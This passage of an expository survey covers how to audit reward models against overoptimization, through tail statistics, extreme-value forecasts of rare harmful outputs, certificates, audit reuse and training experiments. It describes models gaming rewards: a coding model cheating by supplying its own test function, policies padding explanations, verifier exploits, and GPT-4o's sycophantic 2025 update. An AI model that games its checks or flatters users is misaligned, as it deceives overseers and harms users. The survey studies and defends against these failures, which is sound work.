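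The rule needs no labels because it assumes that the curve with the higher average score represents the correct answers. This assumption fails if the reward model scores wrong answers higher on average. The scores may also not form two bell curves, especially for open-ended requests where answers aren't simply right or wrong.

### The tail of the score is not the tail of the error

Generating and scoring more responses is enough to measure the tail of the score. Measuring the tail of the error also requires labels, because the same score can come from an excellent response or a badly overrated one. Yano and colleagues point out that a heavy-tailed score does no harm if the extreme scores belong to correct responses.

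*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) nevertheless uses the score's tail to decide how cautious selection should be. It scales scores to run from 0 to 1 and assumes that the share of responses within a distance u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). If κ is 2, about 10% of responses score above 0.99, and if κ is 0.5, only about 0.01% do. The paper calls the tail heavy when κ is large. Kwa and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" in the usual sense, which can't apply to a score with a maximum.

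For each prompt, their method estimates κ from the highest-scoring responses with a version of the Hill estimator. It then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts. At α = 1, a response's weight grows exponentially with its score, as under a KL penalty. At α = 2, it grows only linearly, as in the cautious algorithm of Huang and colleagues. The method is therefore bold when high scores are rare and cautious when they are plentiful.

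Hsu and colleagues tested it on mathematics, multiple-choice and chat prompts with n up to 1,024. Ordinary best-of-n often improved and then declined, while the cautious algorithm leveled off early. Their method peaked higher than the cautious one and mostly avoided the decline. They warn that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 responses and that scores that form several clusters can distort it.

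Adjusting caution this way may be a sensible default, but it can't show whether the top responses are good. If ten answers score close to the maximum, the estimate of κ is the same whether all ten are right or all wrong.

Gui and colleagues tested whether a simpler label-free measure, the spread of scores in the upper tail, could predict where capping n would help. Its AUC was 0.355 (95% interval 0.133 to 0.589), compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.983 for their labeled tail-excess audit. The spread may therefore be no better than guessing, or even worse. The test did not directly evaluate Best-of-Tails, which they couldn't run on the same data because the scores had no known maximum.

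With labels, an auditor can examine the tail of the error directly. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of bad responses that score above each level. Since these responses all have the same low true reward, differences in their scores are differences in error. A plot that bends steadily downward suggests normally distributed error, a straight line suggests exponential error, and a plot that flattens suggests a heavy tail. But if 1,500 of 3,000 labeled responses are bad, the plot covers only errors that occur in at least about one in 1,500 bad responses, and estimating rarer ones requires extrapolation.

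### Extrapolating from the largest values

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central theorem is that the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, can approach only three kinds of distribution. One arises from power-law tails, one from many distributions with a fixed maximum, and the third, called the Gumbel distribution, from bell curves, exponentials and many others. An analyst who knows which kind applies can fit a simple curve to the largest observations and extend it to larger values.

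Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They tested only a few hundred queries to estimate how likely the most dangerous of, say, 90,000 would be to produce a harmful answer. A single answer to each query provides too little information, because nearly all answers are harmless. So they measured each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer to it is harmful, which is informative even when it is one in a billion.

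They converted each p to a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that scored higher. Equivalently, a log-log plot of −log p for the worst query against the number of queries should be a straight line.

Suppose −log p is 20 for the worst query in 100 and 10 for the worst in 1,000, so it halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. The line then predicts 5 for the worst in 10,000 and 2.5 for the worst in 100,000. The corresponding values of p are about two in a billion, one in 22,000, 0.7% and 8%. A developer who saw no harmful answer in 1,000 queries would have good reason to expect some at a larger scale.

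For the main test, an automated attacker wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the true values. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst case among 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the scores.

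Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some missed by much more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts that used 1,000 test queries to estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 queries missed by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

These experiments forecast the probability of a behavior, not the size of a reward model's errors. An auditor could try the same approach by labeling 1,000 responses, ranking them by how much the reward model overrates them, and extending a line fitted to the largest errors. But human labels are noisy, unlike p, which a program can compute exactly for a fixed output. The largest apparent errors are the most likely to come from labeling mistakes.

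The choice of curve also matters more the further we extrapolate. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in 100 by at least 2, and one in 1,000 by at least 3. If the error grows by 1 with every tenfold increase in rarity, it reaches 9 at one in a billion. If it grows by 50% each time, as under a power law, it reaches 34. Both curves fit the two points, and even ten noisy points may not be enough to distinguish them. Jones and colleagues checked their worst-query forecasts only out to about one in 90,000, and a policy only 11.4 nats from the reference policy could produce an event that rare every time.

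### When the sample lacks a kind of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the forecasts were consistently too optimistic. They measured the probability that a model's response to a real user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with the smallest Qwen3 model, a forecast that used 250 prompts to predict the worst of 2,050 others was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

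The forecast's error has three sources. The first is random variation in which prompts are sampled. With the usual way of fitting ten points, this noise pushes forecasts slightly too high on average. The second is curvature in the true tail. A straight line overshoots if the tail is lighter than exponential and undershoots if it is heavier. The third is a sample that lacks a rare kind of input with much higher scores than the rest.

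Fitting a different curve cannot make up for a kind of input that is missing from the test. If one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual trick, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a set of 100,000 will almost certainly contain several. The smaller test's scores would then come only from ordinary prompts. As Schwarzer and Niekum argue, a forecaster that sees only common inputs cannot predict the scores on rare ones unless the model's behavior on the common inputs carries information about its behavior on the rare ones.

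The same applies to reward models. A curve fitted to their errors on ordinary text may not predict their errors on the emoji answers in Fluri and colleagues' example, or on nonsense that scores well only beyond 2,000 tokens.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore tried changing the model instead of the forecast. In their main experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret when given prompts designed to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong, specially optimized attacks. A test set of 44 prompts contained none of these about 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 891 contained at least one about 94% of the time.

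At each training step, they split the prompts at random into a test set and a deployment set. They made the forecast from the test set and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error on the deployment set. Training could make forecasts accurate by making the model worse, for example by raising the risk on ordinary prompts to match the rare ones. To discourage this, they used only the parts of each update that would lower a prompt's risk. In a run without that safeguard and with a fixed split, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

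With the safeguard, the squared forecast error on new passwords fell about 60-fold, compared with less than 6-fold for training that only lowered the risk. The chance of a leak also fell greatly. In a second experiment, where an agent had to avoid traps on a grid, the error fell 14-fold, but ordinary training to improve performance reduced it by about as much. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method improved forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

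The results suggest that developers can partly control a model's tail. But the largest gains came in artificial settings, and the new test sets contained only kinds of input that had appeared in training. A trick absent from both training and testing could still make the forecast wrong.

The method also needs risk scores for training sets as large as the deployment it simulates. These scores were easy to compute in the password game, where one pass through the network gives the exact probability of a leak. To train a reward model the same way, developers would need the true reward of every response in those sets. That would require far more trusted labels than the audit the forecast was supposed to replace.

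## Certificates computed from audits, and the labels they need

A certificate is an upper bound that holds with a stated probability if its assumptions are true. A forecast fitted to the largest observed errors has no such guarantee. The bound from a clean random sample is a simple certificate, but it only covers how often errors occur. Afrin and Shihab use the variance of the reward model's errors to derive a certificate that bounds how far the model overrates the response that best-of-n selects.

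### From variance to a bound on the winner

Let e be the reward model's error on a random response, minus its average error for that prompt. The average can be left out because it affects every response to the prompt equally and so can't change which one wins. Let v be the variance of e, and suppose that large errors are at least as rare as under a bell curve with that variance. (This is stricter than having a light tail, since exponential tails don't qualify.) The probability that one response's error exceeds t is then at most e^(−t²/2v), and the probability that any of n responses does is at most n times that. Setting n e^(−t²/2v) equal to δ and solving for t gives

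t = √(2v log(n/δ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, none of the n responses, including the winner, has an error above t. A similar argument bounds the winner's expected error by √(2v log n). If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is 0.26 for best-of-32 and 0.53 for best-of-1,000,000. On average, the winner's true reward is at most twice this bound below the best available, because the reward model may overrate the winner and underrate the best response. For an ensemble, v is the variance of the average score's error, which includes all of the error its members share.

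The bound grows slowly with n only because of the assumption about the tail, which a small variance doesn't justify. Suppose a reward model overrates one response in 10,000 by 1 and scores all others perfectly. The standard deviation of its errors is 0.01, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0.04 on the winner's expected error under best-of-10,000. But the 10,000 draws include at least one overrated response 63% of the time, and if one wins, the error is 1.

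Afrin and Shihab therefore also give a version that assumes only a limited range of errors. It works as follows:

1. Declare a range for scores and true reward, such as 0 to 1, and clip all scores to it before looking at any results.
2. Use one set of prompts to fit anything that needs fitting, such as the weights of an ensemble, and keep a separate set for the audit.
3. Draw two responses to each audit prompt, measure the reward model's error on both, and subtract one from the other. This cancels the prompt's average error.
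4. Estimate the variance as half the mean squared difference, and add a correction in case the sample happens to look better than the truth.
5. Use the corrected variance as v in the bound

√(2v log(n/δ)) + (c/3) log(n/δ),

where c is the furthest that any error can lie from its average. The second term is the price of not knowing the shape of the tail. The stated probability applies to a randomly chosen prompt, so the bound could still fail often on particular prompts.

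### Measuring errors without the true reward

Step 3 requires the true reward, which an auditor usually has to replace with a stand-in such as a stronger reward model. If the stand-in equals the true reward plus noise η, the measured error is e − η. The same η enters the measured error of every ensemble member, so it can't be distinguished from shared error, and the variance of η adds to the estimate of v.

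With two stand-ins, the auditor can multiply the two measured errors together instead of squaring one. The average product is

v − Cov(e, η₁) − Cov(e, η₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

If both noises are independent of the reward model's errors and of each other, the last three terms are zero and only v remains.

Independent noise in a single stand-in makes the bound looser but still safe. Errors that the stand-ins share with the reward model are more dangerous because they make the estimate too low. Suppose v is 1 and half of it comes from overrating long answers. If both stand-ins overrate long answers as much as the reward model does, the length error cancels and the estimate is 0.5. The certificate leaves out an error that an optimizer could easily exploit.

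The two real stand-ins that Afrin and Shihab compared probably failed the condition on open-ended prompts, where their scores were negatively correlated. Two measures that each equal the true reward plus independent noise should be negatively correlated only by chance. On school mathematics the correlation was positive, which is consistent with independent noise but doesn't establish it. When at least one of eight answers was correct, one stand-in ranked a correct answer first 73% of the time and the other 66%. Afrin and Shihab consider an exact checker and a held-out reward model a more credible pair than two closely related language models.

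### Valid but empty bounds on mathematics problems

A test of the certificate on school mathematics used such a pair. The audit had 80 prompts with two answers each. The test combined the 31 ensembles that five reward models can form with up to six ways of choosing an answer and five values of n from 2 to 32, producing 855 bounds.

The median estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the correction for having only 80 pairs was about 0.61. All 855 bounds equaled the largest error the declared scale allowed, so every selected answer was certain to satisfy its bound.

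The correction is 4√(log(1/δ)/(2m)) for m pairs, with δ at 0.025, so it is inversely proportional to the square root of m. Reducing it 36-fold, from 0.61 to 0.017, takes about 1,300 times as many pairs, or roughly 100,000 in total. The table shows what larger audits would achieve if the estimated variance stayed at 0.017 and the errors had bell-curve tails.

| Audit pairs | Correction | Upper limit on variance | Bound on the winner's error, best-of-32 |
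|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 2 (no information) |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | 0.034 | 0.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.017 | 0.5 |

Without the bell-curve assumption, even unlimited pairs wouldn't give a useful bound. The second term of the bounded-range formula is 2.9 at n = 2 and 4.8 at n = 32, but no error on this scale can exceed 2. A tighter version that Afrin and Shihab also computed still rules nothing out at n = 32. A variance of 0.017 could come from one response in 60 being overrated by 1 and the rest being scored correctly, in which case best-of-32 would draw an overrated response 42% of the time. The 100,000 pairs would measure the variance well, but a useful bound would also need evidence about the tail of the error distribution.

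When labels are few, labeling winners directly is a better use of them. With the same number of labels, an auditor who ran best-of-32 on 160 prompts and checked each winner would estimate the winners' average overestimate to within about 0.21, with 97.5% confidence. This bounds only the average, and only for n = 32 and that reward model.

### Where certificates give useful answers

Certificates work better when the set of situations is small and data are easy to get. *Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning* (Tavakoli, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) audited 20 trading policies in a simulated market with two regimes and 12 time steps. It bounded how much changing a single action could improve the investor's stated objective. A policy can leave room for such improvement because its reward was badly specified or because its learning was imperfect.

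Each policy's audit used 786,432 observations, or 32,768 for each combination of regime and time step. The true largest possible improvement averaged 0.0009. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the data, gave an average bound of 0.036, 40 times the true value. Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the estimated variance, gave 0.0049 when combined with a better estimate of how the market moves between regimes. Tavakoli and colleagues added both refinements after seeing the first bounds.

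Even 0.0049 may be too loose for a decision. If the investor tolerates a gap of 0.01, the first policy passes with its bound of 0.0050. If the tolerance is 0.001, the audit is inconclusive, although the true gap of 0.0005 would be acceptable.

The mathematics certificate used Hoeffding's inequality for its variance correction. Switching to Bernstein's inequality and using the exact checker for both measures of true reward would reduce the correction to 0.017 with about 5,000 pairs. The bounded-range formula would still give a vacuous bound, because its second term doesn't depend on the number of pairs.

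The portfolio guarantee covers a policy that its developers fixed before the audit. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a certificate that covers every policy at once. Its agents plan with a learned world model, which predicts the state that follows each action. The audit samples the real outcome of every action in every state many times. If the measured probabilities are close to the true ones everywhere, the predicted return of any policy is close to its true return. The certificate therefore holds even for policies and world models fitted to the audit data.

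In one test, a single shared audit of 664 queries was enough to judge 200 proposed changes, each of which could depend on earlier results. Separate audits would have taken 350,400 queries. The tests used small environments, and the main ones had 16 states and four actions each. For a language model, every possible beginning of a response is a different state. An auditor can't sample them all, so a similar guarantee for free-form text would need a proven relationship between the responses the audit covers and those it doesn't.

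Zhu and colleagues also prove that the number of queries must grow with the inverse square of the difference an audit has to detect. By their formula, it takes at least 1,660 queries to tell whether an action succeeds 51% or 49% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of error either way, and at least 166,000 to tell 50.1% from 49.9%.

### When training follows the audit

A certificate for the reference policy describes the reward model's errors on that policy's responses. Training can make rare overrated responses common, so the certificate does not apply to the trained policy, even though it remains correct for the reference policy.

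Some adaptive searches avoid this problem. Afrin and Shihab's bell-curve bound still holds when a search uses earlier scores to choose each new response, as long as the next error still averages zero and meets the same tail limit given everything seen so far. Training against a reward model tends to violate this condition because it makes overrated responses more common. Afrin and Shihab explicitly exclude training in which the policy and the reward model keep adapting to each other.

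Auditors can restore the guarantee by labeling fresh responses from the trained policy. If developers alternate between training and auditing, they must also divide the permitted risk among the audits. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving round k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), which keeps the total within the limit however many rounds there are. With a total risk of 5%, bounding the error frequency at 1% takes about 370 clean labels in the first round, 770 in the tenth, and 6,200 across all ten. Collecting that many labels is feasible, but each result applies only until training resumes.

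### Reusing the same audit data

Developers may prefer to reuse old audit data, especially when an exact checker can grade new responses to the same prompts. Suppose they test 1,000 candidate policies on the same 300 prompts, and each policy errs independently on 2% of responses. A given policy has only a 0.2% chance of making no errors, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 1,000 will make none. Applying the rule of three to that policy as if it were the only one tested would give an upper bound of 1%, which is below its true error rate of 2%.

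The problem gets worse when each candidate depends on earlier results. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) tested this with models that predict the results of grid puzzles. An attacker saw only a model's overall score on 200 hidden items and used 8,000 such scores to choose the model's updates. Apparent improvement exceeded improvement on fresh items by 3.24, although the theoretical limit was 1.64. This happened in all 20 runs.

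Their limit is twice Δ, the largest gap between audited and true loss for any model the search could reach. It holds for any number of steps because total improvement depends only on the first and last models. For N possible models and a loss between 0 and 1, an audit of m items gives

Δ = √(log(2N/δ)/(2m)).

The same formula applies when developers use one labeled set to compare reward models by their average error. With 3,000 labels and 95% confidence, Δ is 0.025 for one reward model and only 0.054 for a million. But a network with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has 2^128,000,000,000 possible settings, and keeping Δ below 0.1 for all of them would take over four trillion labels by this formula. Training reaches far fewer settings, but nobody can simply count them.

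Restricting the information the search gets from the audit is more practical. In Mittal and Gupta's experiment, the attack gained nothing when the auditor rounded the scores, reported only clear improvements, or gave just one score at the end. Using at least 3,200 items also kept the gap below the limit in every run.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive a guarantee from this restriction in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* Their method, REUSE, tests proposed changes to an AI system on a sealed set but returns to the search only which change it accepted, if any. The candidates therefore depend on the sealed data only through the history of these decisions, so an ordinary statistical test is valid for each possible history. REUSE then divides the permitted error among all possible histories.

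Dividing the error this way reduces REUSE's sensitivity less than one might expect. With eight candidates per round, there are about 2.3 trillion possible histories with five acceptances before round 100. Suppose the sealed set has 10,000 tasks, the old and new systems differ on 10% of them, and the total permitted error is 5%. The smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect then rises from 1.2 percentage points in the first round to 3.1 in round 100.

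Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a language model that repeatedly revised a program for classifying forest types. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under other methods were not real improvements, compared with none under REUSE. REUSE's final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) uses a similar count of reachable states to calculate in advance how large a sealed set must be.

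Reusing data can be safe even when the scores aren't hidden. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a developer who picks the best-scoring of several models and then tests an update to it on the same data. Luck has probably inflated the chosen model's score slightly, which makes the update look worse by comparison. They prove that the test keeps its stated limit on false approvals if the developer fixed the update procedure before seeing the data. They also show by counterexample that this guarantee can fail if the developer uses the data to choose the update.

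These studies tested classifiers and other task-solving systems, not reward models, but the statistical problem is the same. Their methods protect against overfitting to the audit items but can't correct faulty labels. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that scoring new inputs with the same biased judge can reveal that a system memorized the old cases, but not that it uses a shortcut that fools the judge on every input. If the judge overrates long answers, a policy that has learned to write them will pass a new audit scored by that judge as easily as it passed the old one.

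## What training runs and released systems have shown

An audit is most useful if its result predicts how much quality developers will lose by optimizing against the audited reward. Researchers can test this in experiments where they know the true reward, by comparing the predicted loss with the actual loss. These experiments are needed because the theorems describe only the worst case.

### Curves fitted to optimized responses

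Before 2022, researchers had often seen overoptimization, but human labels cost too much for anyone to measure it carefully. Gao and colleagues used labels from their gold reward model instead. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 labeled pairs, then tracked the gold score as they optimized language models against the trained reward models.

If x is the square root of the KL divergence, these two curves fit the change in true reward:

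best-of-n: x(a − bx)

reinforcement learning: x(a − b log x)

The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. True reward falls back to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak in the best-of-n curve, and at about 7.4 times in the reinforcement learning curve.

Suppose best-of-n sampling has raised true reward by 0.75 at a KL divergence of 1 nat and by 0.94 at 2.25 nats. The fitted curve for the gain is x(a − bx), where x is the square root of the KL divergence, so dividing each gain by x gives a − bx. The two results are 0.75 and about 0.63, so a is about 1 and b about 0.25, and true reward should peak at 4 nats, near n = 150. If the second gain were 0.90 instead, the predicted peak would move to about 3 nats, so the forecast needs accurate labels.

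Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it at up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and its predictions were accurate.

Despite this success, the curve can't replace an audit before training. To estimate a and b, a developer needs true rewards for responses already optimized against the same reward model. The curve therefore uses results from mild optimization to forecast the effect of stronger optimization of the same kind. A fit for best-of-n doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, which used far more KL divergence to reach the same true reward. A smooth curve also can't predict the effect of a narrow defect that starts to matter only at a much larger n.

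Some of their other findings come closer to a forecast from prior information. The constants changed smoothly with reward model size, so results for some sizes help predict the peak for others. They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of size or amount of training data.

Later work also makes the exact shape of the curve less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. The reinforcement learning curve fit well, but a quadratic in x, the best-of-n form, fit about as well, and the two could give very different forecasts beyond the measured range.

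Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from the number of comparisons in the training data, which developers know before they optimize anything. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, and p is the chance that a response suits a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any others. With 300,000 comparisons and p at one in 1,000, increasing K beyond 6.4 nats can't raise the limit. With 30,000 comparisons and the same p, the cutoff is 4.1 nats.

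In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The law could help developers decide how far to optimize, but p is an idealized quantity that they can't simply look up. The formula limits only how much the policy can improve, so a reward model that errs badly on rare inputs could still make the policy much worse.

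### Testing an audit's forecast with an exact checker

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, directly tested whether an audit before training predicts the damage. Their task, explaining why a set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action, has an exact true reward. Each of the 124,416 possible cases has ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. For each case, a program can list every smallest set of features that forces the decision.

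A language model with 4 billion parameters had to name the features that determined each decision. Its true reward combined precision, the share of the named features that determined the decision, with recall, the share of the determining features that it named. An explanation that names all three determining features and five irrelevant ones has perfect recall but a precision of 3/8, so its combined score is 0.55.

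Arunkumar and colleagues then made faulty versions of this reward. One checked only whether the named features were enough to force the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant extra features. Another ignored the explanation and checked only the decision. Others misread features at random, treated similar features as the same, or used outdated rules.

Before training, they audited the faulty rewards on 60 cases, using prepared explanations of known quality. The audit measured each reward's selection error, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. It also measured whether the reward was too high or too low on average. They then trained the model for 150 steps with each reward. True reward started at 0.73. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

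| Training reward | Average error | Selection error | Updates with any effect | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0% | 93%, 84% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Treats similar features as the same | Too high | 3% | 94%, 92% | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Misreads 5% of features | Too low | 4% | 100% | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% of features | Too low | 14% | 100% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads 30% of features | Too low | 31% | 100% | 0.64 |
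| Checks recall only | Too high | 13% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Checks only that the features suffice | Too high | 21% | 55%, 66% | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | Too high | 50% | 9% | 0.71 |

Selection error alone doesn't predict how much damage a reward does. The reward that checked only the decision was no better than chance at comparing explanations, yet it did less harm than several others. The model already got nearly every decision right, so all its responses to a case usually earned the same reward. The training method uses only differences in reward between responses to the same case, so 137 of the 150 updates had no effect.

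Across the 13 runs with faulty rewards, this formula fit well:

loss of true reward ≈ slope × selection error × share of updates with any effect.

The loss is measured against training with the exact reward. The slope was 1.81 for rewards that were too high on average and 0.77 for those that were too low. With a selection error of 20% and 60% of updates having an effect, the predicted losses are 0.22 and 0.09, respectively.

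Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that an overestimate gives the policy a bad behavior to move towards, while an underestimate mostly wastes good responses. The policies trained on the "features suffice" reward learned to pad their explanations, naming about eight features on average by the end. On held-out cases, one of these policies scored 0.94 on the faulty reward but 0.67 on the true reward.

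In one case, the audit was also a better guide than the researchers' intuition. They expected a reward that used a language model as judge to do harm, because the judge overrated the policy's first explanations. In the audit, the judge ranked explanations well, and its scores were slightly too low on average. Training with this reward gave a true reward of 0.87, the same as the average for training with the exact reward.

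The fit is less impressive as a forecast because Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the slopes after the runs had finished, using a new audit of the rewards on the kinds of cases used in training. Forecasting a new run also requires a short trial to estimate how many updates will have an effect.

In a repeat of the experiment with different software and hardware, rewards that erred upwards again did more damage for the same selection error. But the slopes fell to 0.57 and 0.18, so the predicted losses in the example above would be 0.07 and 0.02. The ratio between the slopes was 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5. Differences in numerical precision, the number of trainable parameters and the length of training didn't explain why the damage was smaller. An audit of this kind can therefore reveal a risk of damage and its likely form, but it can't yet predict the amount.

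The audit also had an advantage in that its prepared explanations included padded ones, and padding is how the policies later exploited the reward. An auditor who hadn't thought of padding might have found a much lower selection error.

The formula is also unreliable for rare errors, because they barely change the selection error. If a reward overrates one response in 1,000, the formula predicts an added loss below 0.004, even if every update has an effect. But training could make that response common. All the damaging rewards in this experiment made frequent mistakes.

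### Choosing what to audit during training

Repairing a reward model before training can postpone the damage. Policies trained with Adv-RM's repaired models improved for two to three times as many steps. Developers can also keep auditing as the policy changes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to use a limited number of careful checks during training in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*.

In one task, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs and received a reward of 3.5 for each one that passed a weak test and 0.5 for each one that failed. The model could cheat by supplying its own test function, which the grader would then run. The problem's real test suite, a stronger check, identified programs that passed only by cheating. Training began from a model that already cheated in 24% of its responses.

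The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws a group of responses to each prompt, here 16. It makes responses with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. GRPO therefore reinforces a cheating response most when few others pass. The cheating response's reward is 2.8 above average if it alone passes, but 0.75 above if 12 of the 16 pass.

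Li and colleagues therefore audited whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes, until they had checked about a third of all passing responses. They gave each cheating response they caught a reward of −2.5, which put the reward for failure halfway between the rewards for detected cheating and for passing.

The size of this penalty affects whether training discourages cheating or merely stops rewarding it. Suppose four of 16 responses pass, all by cheating. Without an audit, their rewards are 2.25 above the group's average. If the auditor catches them and gives them the ordinary reward for failure, all 16 responses earn 0.5, and the group has no effect on training. If the four get −2.5 instead, they are 2.25 below average, so training discourages cheating as strongly as it would have encouraged it without the audit.

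The table shows how often the model cheated in the last ten of 40 training steps.

| Responses audited | Reward for caught cheating | Cheating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 53% |
| Random single responses | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| Random groups | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | Near 0% |
| 8 random groups per step | 0.5 | 42% |
| 8 groups with the fewest passes per step | 0.5 | 46% |
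| 8 groups with the fewest passes per step | −2.5 | 0.04% |

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes also took about half as many checks as auditing random groups, because there were fewer passes to check once cheating had stopped. When a tenth of the passes were checked, cheating ended above 40% in both runs, but checking a fifth kept it below 0.3%.

In a second task, Li and colleagues tried importance-sampling weights. They checked a random 28% of passing responses and enlarged each penalty to make up for cheating in the responses they hadn't checked. On average, this gives the same reward as checking everything. The weighting stopped nearly all the cheating, but accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with their own method. With a full audit, accuracy was within about two points of their method's, so the loss came from the noise of the random checks and not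 from the full-audit reward they were estimating.

They also forecast whether cheating would stop or persist. At the start of a run, they labeled responses to about 1,000 prompts and calculated whether training under the planned audit would, on balance, push towards cheating or away from it. The forecast was right in 33 of 39 runs. They had recorded it in advance for 16 of the 39, and 13 of those forecasts were right. The other three runs ended between the thresholds for success and failure.

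This is good evidence that labels from the current policy can predict the next few dozen steps. But Li and colleagues didn't compare the forecast with a simpler one, and the size of the calculated push didn't reliably predict how much cheating remained after real training. A rule designed to push harder against cheating left more of it, 48% compared with 31%. Cheating was also already common at the start, so the labels were sure to include it. An exploit that appears in one response in 100,000 would probably be missing from both the forecast and the early audits.

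### What a training record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that developers can't in general detect exploitation from the training data they already have, even if audits are expensive and they would rather avoid them. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check accepts or rejects each response. The training record contains every prompt, response, reward, probability and gradient, but no other information about correctness.

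The check gives the same rewards whether the responses it accepts are all correct or include some exploits, so training makes the same updates and leaves the same record. Any alarm based on that record alone must sound equally often in both cases. The argument resembles the earlier proof that an ensemble's scores can't reveal an error all its members share. A monitor that also uses knowledge of what a correct answer looks like may do better, because that knowledge can rule out some possibilities.

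In their simulations, correctness could rise or fall while reward rose in the same way. When 10% of accepted responses were exploits at the start, correctness rose too. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout.

A simple case shows how the initial mix can decide the outcome. Take one prompt with three possible responses, one correct, one exploit and one that the check rejects, and let training adjust each response's score separately. The log-odds of the exploit against the correct response then change at a rate proportional to

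probability of the exploit − probability of the correct response.

The check rewards correct responses and exploits equally, so whichever starts out more common gains on the other. In a large network, reinforcing one response also changes the probability of related ones, so an exploit that starts out rare can become more common if the updates that favor correct responses favor the exploit even more.

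Moya and colleagues propose using audits to correct each update. Their method lowers the probability of exploits the audit has found, but removes any part of that correction that would slow the growth in accepted responses. If the check never rejects a correct response, all the probability the correction takes from exploits goes to correct responses.

In one experiment, a language model with 500 million parameters had to replace a series of digits. The automatic check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. Without audits, the trained model passed the check 99.4% of the time but was correct only 2.2% of the time. With a correction based on audits, it was correct 97.2% of the time when the audits covered every accepted response and 95.2% when they covered a random quarter.

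The formal guarantee requires the audit to cover every exploit the policy might produce at any point during training. Partial coverage can still work if reducing the audited exploits also reduces the others. Coverage was easy in the experiment, where the prompts invited one exploit, copying the hint, so a random quarter of the responses contained plenty of examples. If a second, unrelated exploit were too rare to appear in the audit, there would be no reason to expect the correction to reduce it.

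### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers of released systems don't have an exact true reward, so they judge the results by other means. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where most of those means failed. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

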